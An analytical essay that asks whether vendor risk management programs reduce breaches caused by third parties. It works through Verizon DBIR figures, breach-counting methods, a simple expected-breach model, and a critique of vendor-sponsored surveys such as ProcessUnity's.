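# Does Third-Party Risk Management Reduce Vendor-Caused Breaches?

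## What vendor risk programs do and how they could prevent breaches

Most companies use vendors, also called third parties, for work such as running payroll, hosting files, writing software or answering customer calls. Many vendors store their customers' data or can log in to their customers' systems, so an attacker who breaks into one vendor may get data from many companies. Third-party risk management (TPRM) is the process of selecting, assessing, contracting with, monitoring and dropping vendors to limit the harm they can cause.

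The most important harm here is a breach. Verizon, the US telecommunications company, publishes a yearly study of security failures called the Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR). The *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) defines an incident as any event that compromises information or access to it, and a breach as an incident in which an unauthorized party has definitely obtained data. An attack that only knocks a website offline is usually an incident but not a breach. A vendor-caused breach is one that would not have happened without a weakness or compromise at a vendor. Verizon finds that third parties are involved in 48% of breaches, which explains the interest in TPRM but does not show whether it works.

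### One vendor's path through a program

Suppose a company of a few thousand people hires an outside payroll processor. The processor will store salaries, home addresses and bank details, and will connect to the company's personnel system each month to pick up changes. The *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, published in June 2023 by the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators, describes in detail how to handle such a vendor. The guidance does not have the force of law, but examiners do look at how well a bank manages its vendors.

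The company first adds the processor to a list of all its vendors. The regulators define a vendor relationship broadly enough to include arrangements with no contract or payment, so a free analytics tool on the company's website belongs on the list too. The later steps cover only vendors on the list.

The program then ranks vendors, because nobody can look closely at several hundred of them. The regulators treat an activity as critical if it could expose the bank to significant risk when the vendor fails, or could seriously affect the bank's customers or finances. Payroll would probably qualify, but watering the office plants would not, unless the firm doing it had access to the server room.

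Before signing a contract, the company assesses the vendor's security. It usually sends a security questionnaire, in which the vendor reports on its own controls, such as whether it encrypts stored data and requires multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password). The company may also ask for an attestation, a statement by the vendor or an auditor that certain controls are in place. The regulators suggest looking at the results of penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, and at how far the vendor relies on subcontractors.

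Buyers can do some checks without the vendor's help. In a draft guide to researching vendors, NIST (2024), the US standards agency, listed warning signs that an outsider can often find: staff passwords leaked in earlier breaches, needlessly open network ports, slow patching, and obsolete software. NIST recommends that buyers do some basic research on most of their vendors, including unimportant ones. NIST (2026) released the final version of the guide in July.

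All this evidence has limits. Chen and Anwar (2026) point out in *Fortress and Gatekeeper* that vendors write their own questionnaire answers and that a certificate describes a vendor's controls at a single moment. An assessment reduces breaches only if somebody acts on it, for instance if the company picks another processor or shares less data, or if the processor fixes a weakness. When a vendor will not supply information, the regulators advise a bank to record the gap and then look for other evidence, add its own controls or consider a different vendor.

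The contract turns some of these expectations into obligations. It typically forbids the processor to use the data for anything but the service, gives the customer a right to audit, requires the processor to fix problems an audit finds, and sets terms for subcontractors. It also says when and how the processor must report a breach. Such a report comes too late to stop the original theft, but a prompt one may let the customer change passwords or cut a connection before the attacker gets further. In one case Chen and Anwar describe, the analytics vendor Mixpanel learned on November 9, 2025 that an attacker had been in its systems, and shared the affected dataset with its customer OpenAI on November 25.

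Other clauses, on insurance and liability for losses, mostly shift the cost of a breach from one party to the other. They prevent breaches only to the extent that the prospect of paying makes the vendor more careful. A small customer may get none of these terms from a large vendor with a standard contract, a difficulty the regulators acknowledge.

While the processor is at work, the company monitors it by reading new audit reports, holding meetings, and watching for changes such as financial trouble, the loss of key staff or a new subcontractor. The regulators also recommend that banks regularly test their own controls meant to limit the risk from vendors, and sometimes directly test the controls of higher-risk vendors.

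When the contract ends, the company gets its data back or has the processor destroy it, and closes the processor's accounts and connections. Closing them is easy to neglect because no one is waiting for it to happen, but an attacker could still get in through an account left open. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit that publishes security baselines, recommends removing inactive accounts in *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*.

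### How a breach arrives through a vendor

Verizon's analysts sort breaches that involve vendors into three types, and TechTarget's trade press summary, *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, describes each with an example.

In one type of breach, the attacker gets in through a flaw in a vendor's product that the customer runs in its own environment. Verizon's analysts consider the point of entry to be under the customer's control. That makes sense for an ordinary software flaw, because the customer can install the fix or keep the product off the open internet. It fits poorly with TechTarget's example, the breach of the software maker SolarWinds, because attackers had hidden code in a routine update and customers let them in by installing it.

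In another type of breach, the attacker takes the data from where the vendor holds it. The attacker may break into the vendor or, as the security practitioner jcmunera explains in *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), steal the customer's own credentials for the vendor's service. Verizon's example is the campaign against customers of Snowflake, a company that stores and processes data in the cloud. In such an attack, the payroll company would lose its salary records without an intruder entering its network.

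In the remaining type of breach, the attacker compromises the vendor and then uses the vendor's access to enter the customer's systems, as happened to the retailer Target more than a decade ago. The payroll processor's monthly link to the personnel system could be used this way, and how much an attacker could do would depend on what the company lets the processor's account see and change.

Real attacks can combine the types. Drift, a chat application from Salesloft, connected to its customers' accounts on other services using OAuth tokens, which let one application act inside another without a password. According to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, attackers got into Salesloft's code repository in the spring of 2025 and in August stole OAuth tokens from Drift's cloud environment, which they used to take customer data from Salesforce, a host of sales records. The Cloud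 Security Alliance concludes that any company that grants vendor applications broad, lasting permissions is exposed when the vendor is breached. According to jcmunera, the case combined a vendor connection with a vendor that hosts data, and a single questionnaire for every vendor will not find the problems specific to each type.

Customers can do something about break-ins at other companies, according to Verizon analysts quoted by TechTarget. The analysts trace many of these incidents to missing multifactor authentication, unchanged credentials, or accounts with more access than they needed. Some of those faults lie on the customer's side, where it can correct them without asking the vendor for anything.

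### A model of expected breaches

A small model helps to compare what the steps of a program could achieve. NIST describes cybersecurity risk as the likelihood that threats exploit vulnerabilities and cause an impact. For vendors, one can split that into the chance that a vendor suffers a compromise in a given year and its reach, meaning the chance that the compromise extends to the customer's own data or systems. Then:

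Expected vendor-caused breaches per year = sum over all vendors of (chance of compromise × reach)

For a flaw in a product, "compromise" means attackers have a usable way into the product, and "reach" means the chance that they get through the customer's copy.

A program can lower total risk by reducing the number of vendors, their chance of compromise, or their reach. Rejecting a weak vendor during assessment, or requiring it to fix security problems, lowers the chance of compromise. Sharing less data, narrowing permissions and closing old accounts reduce reach. Dropping a vendor removes its risk, but if the company moves the same data to a remaining vendor, that vendor's reach may grow and offset some of the gain.

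Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm has 200 vendors. Each has a 2% chance of being compromised per year, and each compromise has a 25% chance of causing a breach at the firm, so the firm expects 200 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 1.0 breach a year. If it assesses 80 of the vendors and this cuts their chance of compromise by a quarter, to 1.5%, the expected number falls to 0.9 (0.3 from the assessed vendors and 0.6 from the other 120). If it instead halves the chance that a compromise at any vendor causes a breach at the firm, the expected number falls to 0.5.

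| Illustrative case | Expected breaches per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| No program | 1.0 | 63% |
| Assess 80 vendors, cut their chance of compromise by a quarter | 0.9 | 59% |
| Drop 50 vendors | 0.75 | 53% |
| Assess 80 vendors, cut their chance of compromise to zero | 0.6 | 45% |
| Halve reach for all vendors | 0.5 | 39% |

The last column assumes that vendors are compromised independently, which is optimistic because many share subcontractors and software. If one event can compromise thirty vendors at once, the expected number of breaches stays the same for a given risk per vendor, but there are more quiet years and some very bad ones.

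In this example, even a perfect assessment of 80 vendors does less than halving reach, because 120 vendors go unexamined. That result depends on every vendor having the same reach, and firms rank vendors because reach varies. Suppose instead that the 80 assessed vendors have a reach of 50% and the others about 8%, which leaves the starting total at 1.0. The same modest assessment then lowers the total to 0.8, and a perfect one lowers it to 0.2. To judge the case for assessment, a firm would therefore have to know whether it has picked the vendors with the most reach and how much their security improves as a result. Halving reach can also stop a vendor from doing its job. A payroll processor cannot pay people without their bank details, and some vendors may have little access that can be taken away.

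The model includes the number of breaches but not their size. It also holds attackers' choice of targets fixed, though they might well turn to an easier vendor if one became harder to break into.

### What would have happened without the program

To know whether a program works, we need to compare the firm's breaches with the number it would have had over the same period without the program. Nobody can observe that number, so researchers usually substitute the breach record of other firms or of the same firm in earlier years, which can be misleading.

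Even in a fair comparison, chance can hide a program's effect. In the example, a firm without a program has a 37% chance of a year with no breach, and a firm that assesses its vendors has a 41% chance, so an executive can learn almost nothing about the program from one clean year. If breaches strike independently, a one-year study would need roughly 1,500 firms in each group to distinguish an average of 0.9 breaches per firm from 1.0 by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real effect). Distinguishing 0.5 from 1.0 would take about 50 firms in each group. If true breach rates were a tenth as high, both sample sizes would be about ten times larger.

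Studying more firms does not remove confounding, which occurs when a third factor affects both whether a firm has a program and how many breaches it has. Company size is an obvious example. On the figures above, a firm with 100 vendors and no program expects 0.5 breaches a year. A firm with 400 vendors expects 2.0, or 1.8 if its program cuts breaches by a tenth. The program works, but the firm that has it still expects more than three times as many breaches. The same thing can happen within one company. Bank regulators tell banks to watch their riskiest vendors most closely, so comparing closely watched vendors with neglected ones could easily make monitoring look harmful.

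A selection effect can instead make a program look more effective than it is. For example, a payroll processor with a careful security team may apply for a security certificate because it can pass with little extra work, while a processor without such a team doesn't apply. If certified processors later have fewer breaches, that may be only because they were already careful.

Sometimes a vendor breach leads a company to strengthen its risk program, which is reverse causation. Chen and Anwar describe how OpenAI responded after an attacker exported data on its users from Mixpanel, which may have included names and email addresses. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, expanded security reviews across its vendors and raised its requirements for them. A researcher who surveyed companies a few months later would have found a stricter program and a recent vendor breach at the same firm, and might have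 concluded that strict programs are ineffective. A study that records when each control began can at least exclude breaches that came before it.

Detection bias can distort breach counts because companies that are better at learning of breaches report more of them. Suppose a payroll processor loses the records of two customers on the same night. One customer has a contract that requires the processor to report the theft and an employee who reads such notices. The other has neither and never finds out. In a survey, the better-run company reports one breach and the other reports none. Verizon's analysts similarly warn that differences between industries can reflect different reporting rules and degrees of outside scrutiny. A company that starts a program may therefore see its count of vendor-caused breaches rise at first, even while the true number is falling.

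## What breach statistics say about vendor involvement

The share of breaches with third-party involvement in Verizon's annual report rose from 15% in the 2024 edition to 30% in 2025 and 48% in 2026. These figures alone don't prove that customers need vendor risk tools, as a company selling them could claim, or that existing programs are failing, as a skeptic could claim.

### Verizon's three editions

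Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) introduced the measure and put the previous year's figure at 9%. Verizon (2025) reported that the figure had doubled since the 2024 edition, to 30%, and Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) reported a rise to 48%. Each edition covers the twelve months ending in October of the previous year.

| Edition | Period | Breaches analyzed | Third-party involvement | Number with third-party involvement | Breaches using an exploited software flaw |
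|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Nov 2022 to Oct 2023 | 10,626 | 15% | about 1,600 | about 10% |
| 2025 | Nov 2023 to Oct 2024 | 12,195 | 30% | about 3,700 | 18% |
| 2026 | Nov 2024 to Oct 2025 | 22,625 | 48% | about 10,900 | about 27% |

The number of breaches with third-party involvement is the share multiplied by the total. For exploited flaws, Verizon's headline figures are about 15%, 20% and 31%, but these exclude breaches caused by employees' mistakes or misuse. The table shows the first and last converted to shares of all breaches. The 18% comes from *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025), a summary of that year's edition in the trade magazine *Security Management*.

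### What counts as third-party involvement

Verizon's 2024 Data Breach Investigations Report describes its definition of third-party involvement as the broadest possible. It counts breaches in which attackers got in through a business partner or took data from a vendor that stored or processed it. It also counts poisoned software updates, as at SolarWinds and the phone software maker 3CX, and cases in which thieves hijacked a partner's vehicle to get into a building.

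They also included attacks that exploited a flaw in a vendor's software. They admitted that this was controversial, but argued that software makers may have too little incentive to prevent flaws, while their customers suffer the consequences. They described the whole category as breaches that an organization could potentially prevent or mitigate by choosing vendors with better security records. According to Security Management, Alex Pinto, who leads the research, likewise said that the 2025 figure includes software vulnerabilities because a customer's choice of vendor influences whether the customer is vulnerable.

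In the 2026 edition, Verizon groups the cases into the three types described earlier and presents them as a reminder of the existing definition. They cover much the same ground as the 2024 wording, so the definition seems fairly stable, although it treats customers' own mistakes unevenly. In 2024 Verizon left out attacks on badly configured software because the customer's administrators might be to blame, but in 2026 it counts the theft of a customer's password for a vendor's service, even though the customer may have lost the password and failed to require a second proof of identity.

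Third-party involvement thus covers more than vendor-caused breaches. If an attacker exploits a flaw that a company left unpatched for a year after the vendor released a fix, the breach counts toward the 48%. A questionnaire about the vendor's controls would probably not have prevented it.

### How the share could rise without worse vendors

Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, the share of breaches in which attackers exploited a software flaw rose by about 9 percentage points, while the share involving a third party rose by 18. Exploitation could therefore account for roughly half of the increase in third-party involvement. This estimate is rough because some exploited flaws are in software the victim wrote, and because the 2026 exploitation figure includes only breaches in which exploitation was the first known step.

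This could have happened without vendors becoming more careless. Attackers may have turned to software flaws because they found them easier to use than stolen passwords. Customers also fell behind on patching. They fully patched only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those known to be under attack, down from 38% a year earlier. But the typical organization also had more of these flaws to patch, 16 instead of 11, which could mean that vendors shipped worse software or that attackers got better at finding its weak points.

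The mix of other breaches has changed too. Employees' mistakes, such as sending a file to the wrong person, made up 25% of breaches in the 2024 edition, 12% in 2025 and 8% in 2026. The 2024 figure was high partly because Verizon had just added data from several bodies that collect legally required breach notices. If vendors had been involved in none of the mistakes and a constant fifth of all other breaches, their overall share would still have risen from 15% to 18% over the three editions. That is a small part of the actual rise, but it would have happened without any change in what vendors or their customers did.

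Changes in how Verizon collects data may matter more. For the 2026 edition, the company widened its group of contributors and gathered more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns and from the activity of ransomware gangs, and the number of breaches nearly doubled. If the earlier sources had again supplied 12,195 breaches, 30% of them involving vendors, then vendor involvement in 69% of the additional 10,430 would have been enough to raise the overall share to 48%. Verizon reports 68% for retail, so a share that high is possible, particularly since mass extortion campaigns often exploit one widely used product. Vendor breaches may well have become more common too, but readers can't tell from the series how much of the increase comes from changes in what Verizon collects.

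### One vendor breach or many

Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2023) explain in *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* that researchers can count a breach at one vendor as a single event or as a series of events at the vendor and all of its affected clients. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, whose archive many researchers use, counts it as a single event. State attorneys general, who receive the notices that US laws require companies to file, end up with a series.

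When attackers got into the reservation system of the travel company Sabre in 2017, the Clearinghouse recorded one breach, under Sabre. The state records list separate breaches for Sabre and for the businesses that used its system, because each had to report for itself.

The counting method can change both the vendor share of breaches and its trend. Take an invented year with 900 ordinary breaches and 10 vendor breaches, each of which exposes the data of 30 clients. If each vendor breach counts once, vendors account for 10 of 910 breaches, or about 1%. If each affected client counts as a separate breach, they account for 300 of 1,200, or 25%. Suppose the number of ordinary and vendor breaches stays the same the next year, but the vendors have grown and each vendor breach affects 60 clients. The vendor share stays at about 1% under the first method and rises to 40% under the second.

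Avanzi and colleagues recommend counting every affected company. They argue that counting only the vendor understates how often businesses lose data, what it costs them and how much they depend on common suppliers. Counting every affected company also suits a company deciding whether to run a vendor program, since it cares about its own chance of a breach. The number of separate vendor compromises is a better measure of whether vendors are getting less secure.

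Verizon sorts its cases by victim organization, so one campaign can presumably supply many of them. That makes its percentages less certain than they look. Verizon gives a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points for figures that use all breaches. Such margins normally treat every breach as a separate draw, but hundreds of breaches from one campaign enter the data together or not at all. Adding or removing one large campaign could change the share of breaches involving vendors by more than a percentage point.

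A study of breach notices in eight states found that the number of breaches was fairly stable before 2020 and rose afterwards. Reporting delays also grew longer. These delays could especially affect counts of vendor breaches, because a client often learns of a breach only when the vendor tells it, and some clients will report too late to be included in that year's statistics.

### What a share leaves out

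The share of breaches that involve vendors would be the wrong measure of vendor programs even if the data were perfect, because it also depends on how many other breaches occur. Suppose 1,000 firms suffer 100 breaches in a year, 30 of them through vendors. The next year, all the firms adopt a program that prevents a third of vendor breaches, leaving 20, while better email filters cut other breaches from 70 to 35. Vendors now account for 20 of 55 breaches, so their share has risen from 30% to 36% even though the program worked.

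The vendor share can also fall when a program is useless. If a wave of phishing adds 50 other breaches while vendor breaches stay at 30, the share falls from 30% to 20%. An executive who looked only at the share would keep this program and cancel the one that worked.

To determine whether third-party risk management reduces vendor-caused breaches, we would need to compare the rate of these breaches per firm with and without a program. Verizon collects data on breaches, so it has no record of how many firms used vendors without being breached, or how many vendors they used. Its figures also don't separate victims that had vendor programs from those that didn't.

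Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote an appendix to the 2026 edition, says a case appears in the data only if the attack succeeds, someone notices it, the record meets Verizon's standards, and the record reaches one of the contributors. The data therefore leave out attacks that a program stops. If a customer persuades its payroll processor to fix a vulnerability and an attacker later gives up, the data won't include that attack.

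Verizon's analysts describe their work as exploratory, say that correlation is the best they can offer, and leave proof of causation to randomized trials.

### The comparison between sectors

In the 2026 edition, Verizon finds third-party involvement in 34% of breaches in finance and insurance, against 61% in manufacturing. Vendor programs may explain some of the difference, since bank regulators expect banks to manage their vendors, but Verizon warns that reporting rules and sample sizes also differ.

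Reporting rules can greatly change the number and size of the breaches that get reported. Avanzi and colleagues cite Australia, where breach notifications rose by 712% in the first year after reporting changed from voluntary to mandatory. In the United States, Indiana requires companies to report any breach that affects a resident, while Washington sets a threshold of 500 residents. Only 7% of the breaches that Indiana publishes affect more than 500 of its residents, compared with 90% of Washington's. A sector that must report every small mistake will report many breaches that involve no vendor, so its third-party share will look low.

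Verizon's sector figures include the share of breaches that insiders caused, mostly by accident. As a rough correction, the third column below recalculates the third-party share without those breaches, assuming none of them involved a vendor.

| Sector | Third-party involvement | Insider breaches | Third-party share without insider breaches | Breaches that began with an exploited flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
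| Healthcare | 32% | 19% | 40% | 20% |
| Finance and insurance | 34% | 12% | 39% | 22% |
| Public administration | 36% | 44% | 64% | 40% |
| Education | 40% | 22% | 51% | 34% |
| Manufacturing | 61% | 5% | 64% | 38% |
| Retail | 68% | 1% | 69% | 42% |

When insider breaches are counted, government bodies and banks have nearly the same third-party share of breaches, and government bodies are 25 points below manufacturers. Excluding insider breaches closes that gap. Banks still have a much lower share than manufacturers, 39% against 64%, so insider breaches do not explain that difference.

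The final column suggests another explanation. Third-party shares are high in sectors where attackers often get in through software flaws, and lowest in the two sectors where they do so least. This is partly true by definition, because Verizon counts most exploited flaws as third-party involvement. Banks may have a low share because they patch faster, they have fewer exposed systems or criminals find other ways to rob them. They may also choose better vendors, but the table can't separate that effect from the others. Hospitals have almost the same figures as banks, so anyone who credits bank supervision for the low share also has to explain the low share in hospitals.

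Comparing firms by size also gives little evidence about whether formal programs work, though large firms are more likely to have them. Verizon finds third-party involvement in 55% of breaches at small and medium-sized businesses, compared with 48% of all breaches. But insiders caused 12% of all breaches and almost none of those at smaller businesses. Excluding insider breaches raises the overall figure to 55% as well. Verizon also doesn't know the victim's size in about two-thirds of its breaches, and only 466 are from organizations it knows to be large.

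### Banks and the providers they share

SecurityScorecard, a company that sells security ratings, found that 97% of the 100 largest US banks had a third-party breach, although only 6% of the vendors had been compromised. The 97% is a share of banks, so it doesn't contradict Verizon's 34%, which is a share of breaches.

The 97% is also less surprising if it includes every bank with at least one compromised vendor, because it then follows almost automatically from the 6%. A bank with 57 vendors, each with an independent 6% chance of compromise, has a 97% chance that at least one is compromised, and a large bank has many more vendors than that. In terms of the earlier model, such a count reflects the chance of compromise but not reach. A bank that had given the compromised vendor only an office address would count the same as one that had given it a customer database.

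Vendors aren't independent, however, and a few of them serve nearly every large financial institution. *Cyber Vulnerabilities at Large US Financial Institutions and Their Third-Party Service Providers* (2025), by Chang, Dice and colleagues, mostly Federal Reserve economists, covers the 100 largest US banks and the 100 largest other financial institutions. It uses data from CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk, to identify about 200 providers whose failure could hurt many firms at once. Amazon's cloud service, Microsoft's cloud and email services, the certificate company DigiCert and the network company Cloudflare each had connections to at least 95 of the banks and 95 of the other institutions. If any one of these were compromised, a figure like SecurityScorecard's could reach 95% in a day.

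The economists placed about 55% of the shared providers in a high-risk group, compared with 42% of the other financial institutions and 27% of the banks. A firm is in this group if it scores low on security, judged mostly from signs that outsiders can see, and high on exposure to attack. The exposure score takes account of a firm's size, so a very large provider may be in the group partly because of its size.

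The scores have some relation to real incidents. Across 151 of the financial firms, the predicted chance of an incident rose from about 2% to 10% as exposure grew relative to security, but the model explained only around 1% of the variation. Chang and colleagues did not test whether the scores predict incidents at the providers themselves.

They then simulated attacks on shared providers 50,000 times. In the worst 0.1% of outcomes, routine incidents cost the 100 banks about $3.5 billion in a year. The most expensive provider scenario, a theft of data from a leading online retail platform, reached $83.9 billion. The paper's headline figure, losses about 60 times larger than routine ones, adds up the worst outcomes of six scenarios that are very unlikely to happen together. In most scenarios, most losses come from interrupted business, so they would not all count as breaches in the sense used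 here.

Risk management programs are less able to prevent breaches at providers that many banks share, and their effect there is harder to measure. One bank's questionnaire is unlikely to change how Amazon runs its cloud, and few banks could stop using it. When such a provider fails, banks with strict programs are counted as victims alongside banks with lax ones. A strict bank may have lost less because it had limited the provider's access, but Chang and colleagues could not check this because they had no information on how the institutions manage cyber risk.

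In 2023 criminals exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, and stole data from more than two thousand organizations, at an estimated total cost of over $10 billion. Verizon's sample for that year includes only about 1,600 breaches with third-party involvement of any kind, so it must have missed a good part of this campaign.

### The cost of a vendor breach

Breaches through vendors also cost roughly 10% more than the average breach in 2025, based on IBM's figures. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* put the average cost of breaches that began with a vendor or supply chain compromise at $4.91 million, just behind attacks by malicious insiders at $4.92 million. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* gives a global average of $4.99 million for all breaches, 12% more than the year before, which implies a 2025 average of about $4.46 million. IBM's headline results for 2026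 do not include a separate figure for vendors.

In the 2025 study, about 13% of organizations reported breaches involving their AI models or applications. The most common cause was a compromised app, plug-in or software interface in the AI supply chain.

Firms sometimes justify a program's budget by calculating an expected loss, which is the cost of a breach multiplied by the expected number of breaches. The hypothetical firm from earlier, which cut its expected breaches from 1.0 to 0.9 a year by assessing 80 vendors, would save about $490,000 a year at IBM's 2025 cost per breach. The cost comes from IBM's survey, but the reduction of 0.1 is an assumption, and a buyer of such a program needs to know the actual reduction.

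### What the figures establish

Vendors are a common factor in breaches even on a narrow definition that excludes exploited software flaws. About 6,200 breaches in the 2026 edition began with such a flaw. Even if all of them were in the third-party total, at least 4,600 other breaches, or about 21% of the whole sample, involved a third party. These came through data that vendors held, vendors' connections to their customers, or tampered software. The same calculation for the 2025 edition gives about 12%, so this share has grown too, though the change in Verizon's sources may be part of the reason.

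The shares also limit what vendor programs could achieve in a sample like Verizon's. A program that prevented every breach with third-party involvement would eliminate 48% of all breaches. A program that prevented a quarter of those would eliminate 12%, or about 5% if it had no effect on exploited software flaws. On these figures, vendor assessment alone could not halve a firm's breaches unless the firm depends on vendors far more than the typical victim does.

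## What surveys of vendor risk programs show

Verizon's records describe breaches but not the victims' vendor programs. In a survey, the same person can describe a company's program and say how many breaches came through its vendors. Companies that sell vendor risk software or services published or paid for all the surveys discussed here. Most of the surveys report the answers about programs separately from the answers about breaches.

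### Who answered the ProcessUnity survey

The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, ran the survey behind ProcessUnity's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments 2026* (2026). ProcessUnity sells vendor risk software and access to a shared exchange of vendor risk data. The institute started from a list of 45,675 people around the world and got usable answers from 1,465, or 3.2%. All of them said they help assess the risks of outsourcing. The institute's summary, in the Ponemon Sullivan Report's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments*, describes them as IT and IT security practitioners, so many were probably rating work that they or their colleagues do.

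Respondents first rated their program's maturity, meaning how formal and complete it is. Informal programs made up 22%, and 30% were "reactive", with manual and inconsistent assessments. Another 29% were "proactive", with standard assessments for most vendors, and 19% were "optimized", with automation and continuous monitoring as well. The levels describe procedures, so a company could reach the top level regardless of how many breaches it had.

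Respondents also rated, from 1 to 10, how well their assessments reduce the likelihood of a third-party data breach. ProcessUnity counts a rating of 7 or higher as effective, and 53% chose one, but only 49% said their company measures effectiveness. Of the companies that do, 49% track the increase in completed assessments, 37% the share of assessments that are complete and accurate, and 36% whether they have enough staff. The answer options also included regulatory fines and corrective actions but not the number of vendor breaches, so the 53% mostly reflects respondents' impressions.

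Programs also differ in what they examine. Only 58% of respondents said their vendor assessments cover cybersecurity. The others may thoroughly check vendors' finances or operations, but those checks are unlikely to prevent many breaches.

In ProcessUnity's survey, 41% of respondents said their company had no program that assesses vendors. ProcessUnity does not say whether these people later rated their programs. If they did, at least 19% of all respondents said they had no program and then rated it above the lowest level. ProcessUnity does not publish a comparison of breach counts between the 41% and the other 59%, which would have been the survey's closest equivalent to a test of whether vendor programs reduce breaches.

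### What respondents counted as a breach

The institute asked how many "data breaches or security incidents caused by third parties" each organization had experienced in the past 12 months. Ten percent answered none, 25% one to five, 17% six to ten, 24% eleven to twenty, 15% twenty-one to thirty, and 5% more than thirty, while 4% were unsure. The institute estimated an average of 12 from these ranges.

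ProcessUnity often shortens this to 12 third-party breaches a year, but the question also covers incidents in which nobody obtained any data. If the respondents all worked for different companies, those companies had about 17,600 such incidents in a year. Verizon's 2026 edition, which draws on contributors around the world, contains about 10,900 breaches with third-party involvement. Verizon misses many breaches, but the gap also suggests that respondents included smaller events. The most common consequence was disrupted operations (64%), which a vendor outage can cause without exposing any data. Still, 30% of respondents reported theft of intellectual property.

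ProcessUnity's figure of 90% with at least one breach counts everyone who did not answer "none", including those who were unsure. The share who reported a breach was 86%. The difference matters little, because those respondents make up about 90% of the people who gave a definite answer.

### Whether confidence goes with fewer incidents

ProcessUnity reports that 66% of companies with more than 10,000 employees consider their assessments effective, compared with 40% of smaller companies. The share that had at least one incident was about the same, at 89% of the larger companies and 92% of the smaller ones. ProcessUnity concludes that "confidence does not correlate with reduced incident frequency".

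To support that conclusion, the analysts would have to compare incident counts at confident and unconfident companies. They have both answers from each respondent, but their tables break incident counts down only by region, company size and industry, not by confidence or maturity.

The figures for smaller companies also look wrong. In the appendix, their incident counts match those of Asia-Pacific respondents in all seven rows. Their headcounts match too, so 31% of the companies with fewer than 10,000 employees are listed as having more than 10,000. Somebody probably pasted regional figures into the wrong table. The confidence figures do not match the regional ones, but the overall 53% is the simple average of 66% for larger companies and 40% for smaller ones. Smaller companies make up 65% of the sample, so the overall figure should be about 49%.

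Even if the figures are right, the programs could still be preventing many incidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small company has 1,000 vendors, each with a 0.25% chance per year of causing it an incident. It expects 2.5 incidents a year and has a 92% chance of at least one. A large company with 4,000 such vendors would expect 10 incidents and almost certainly have at least one. If its program prevents 78% of them, it expects 2.2 and has an 89% chance of at least one. These two percentages match the survey's. Useless programs could also produce similar percentages if both groups had about the same number of vendors that matter.

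To choose between these explanations, we would need the number of vendors at large and small companies. ProcessUnity has a table with that title, but it sorts companies by number of vendors, not number of employees, so every company with up to 5,000 vendors counts as small.

Similar incident rates at large and smaller companies are not enough to show that large companies' confidence is unfounded. They also don't show that dedicated vendor risk platforms like ProcessUnity's fail to work, though ProcessUnity's reasoning would imply it, since large companies are more likely to use one (69% against 48%). The institute asked about both platform use and incidents, so it could have compared incident counts between companies that use a platform and companies that don't, but that comparison is missing too.

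In the regional tables, North American companies have 3,810 vendors on average and 12 incidents a year, or about 3 per 1,000 vendors. Companies in Europe, the Middle East and Africa have 1,943 vendors and 11 incidents, or nearly 6 per 1,000. North Americans are also more confident, with 60% calling their assessments effective compared with 45%. Their lower incident rate may not mean that this confidence is justified, because self-rated maturity is almost the same in the two regions, with 49% and 47% in the top two levels. The additional North American vendors may also be mostly caterers and consultants who hold no data, in which case dividing by the number of vendors makes North American programs look better than they are.

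The appendix has separate columns for seven industries. In the table below, the first column of figures combines the top effectiveness ratings (7 to 10), and the second combines the top maturity ratings (proactive or optimized).

| Industry | Rate assessments effective | Rate program mature | No incidents | More than ten incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial services | 60% | 42% | 10% | 43% |
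| Health and pharmaceutical | 54% | 48% | 10% | 39% |
| Industrial and manufacturing | 52% | 50% | 13% | 42% |
| Technology and software | 52% | 48% | 9% | 45% |
| Services | 51% | 45% | 13% | 40% |
| Retail | 49% | 44% | 8% | 43% |
| Public sector | 45% | 50% | 8% | 49% |

Industries where more respondents were confident in their assessments had slightly fewer companies with more than ten incidents, while industries where more respondents called their programs mature had slightly more. Both patterns disappear when the public sector is left out, and some of the groups are small (about 73 people for retail). ProcessUnity's heading that financial firms report the most third-party breaches does not match these figures, in which government bodies and technology companies report more. Financial firms are the most confident in their assessments but the least likely to call their programs mature.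 Confidence and maturity evidently measure different things, so a study that used one as a stand-in for the other would go wrong.

A table showing incidents by level of confidence or maturity would be better evidence than any of this. Readers would still have to consider that better programs may notice more incidents and that companies may tighten their programs after a breach.

### How many vendors the programs cover

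Respondents to the ProcessUnity survey had an average of 2,643 vendors and assessed 36% of them, or about 950. Companies in a 2024 study by Prevalent, which sells vendor risk software, managed about 33% of their vendors, according to Mitratech, a software company that bought Prevalent in October 2024.

ProcessUnity treats the unassessed majority of vendors as a blind spot, but most of its survey respondents don't. When the institute asked what share of their vendors they should assess, the average answer was 38%, two percentage points more than they do assess.

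Consultants at KPMG describe nearly the opposite problem. In *Achieving resilience in third-party risk management* (2026), they say that some clients try to screen tens of thousands of vendors when perhaps 10% to 20% warrant a deeper look. They base that range on their experience with clients, not on the survey. Each company's view suits its business, since ProcessUnity sells software that helps a company assess more vendors and KPMG sells a service that takes over part of the work. In terms of the earlier model, the two companies disagree about where the reach lies. If a fifth of vendors hold nearly all the sensitive data and access, covering 36% could be enough, provided the company picked the right ones. None of the surveys reports what share of the vendors with sensitive access a company had assessed.

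The coverage figures may also be too high. In the ProcessUnity survey, 63% of respondents said one assessment takes their team more than 40 hours. At 40 hours each, 950 assessments would take 38,000 hours, or about 21 people working full time for a year, but the average team has nine. Companies may outsource some of the work or assess each vendor only every few years, and those with the most vendors may do the quickest assessments. If none of this explains the gap, many of these answers must be guesses.

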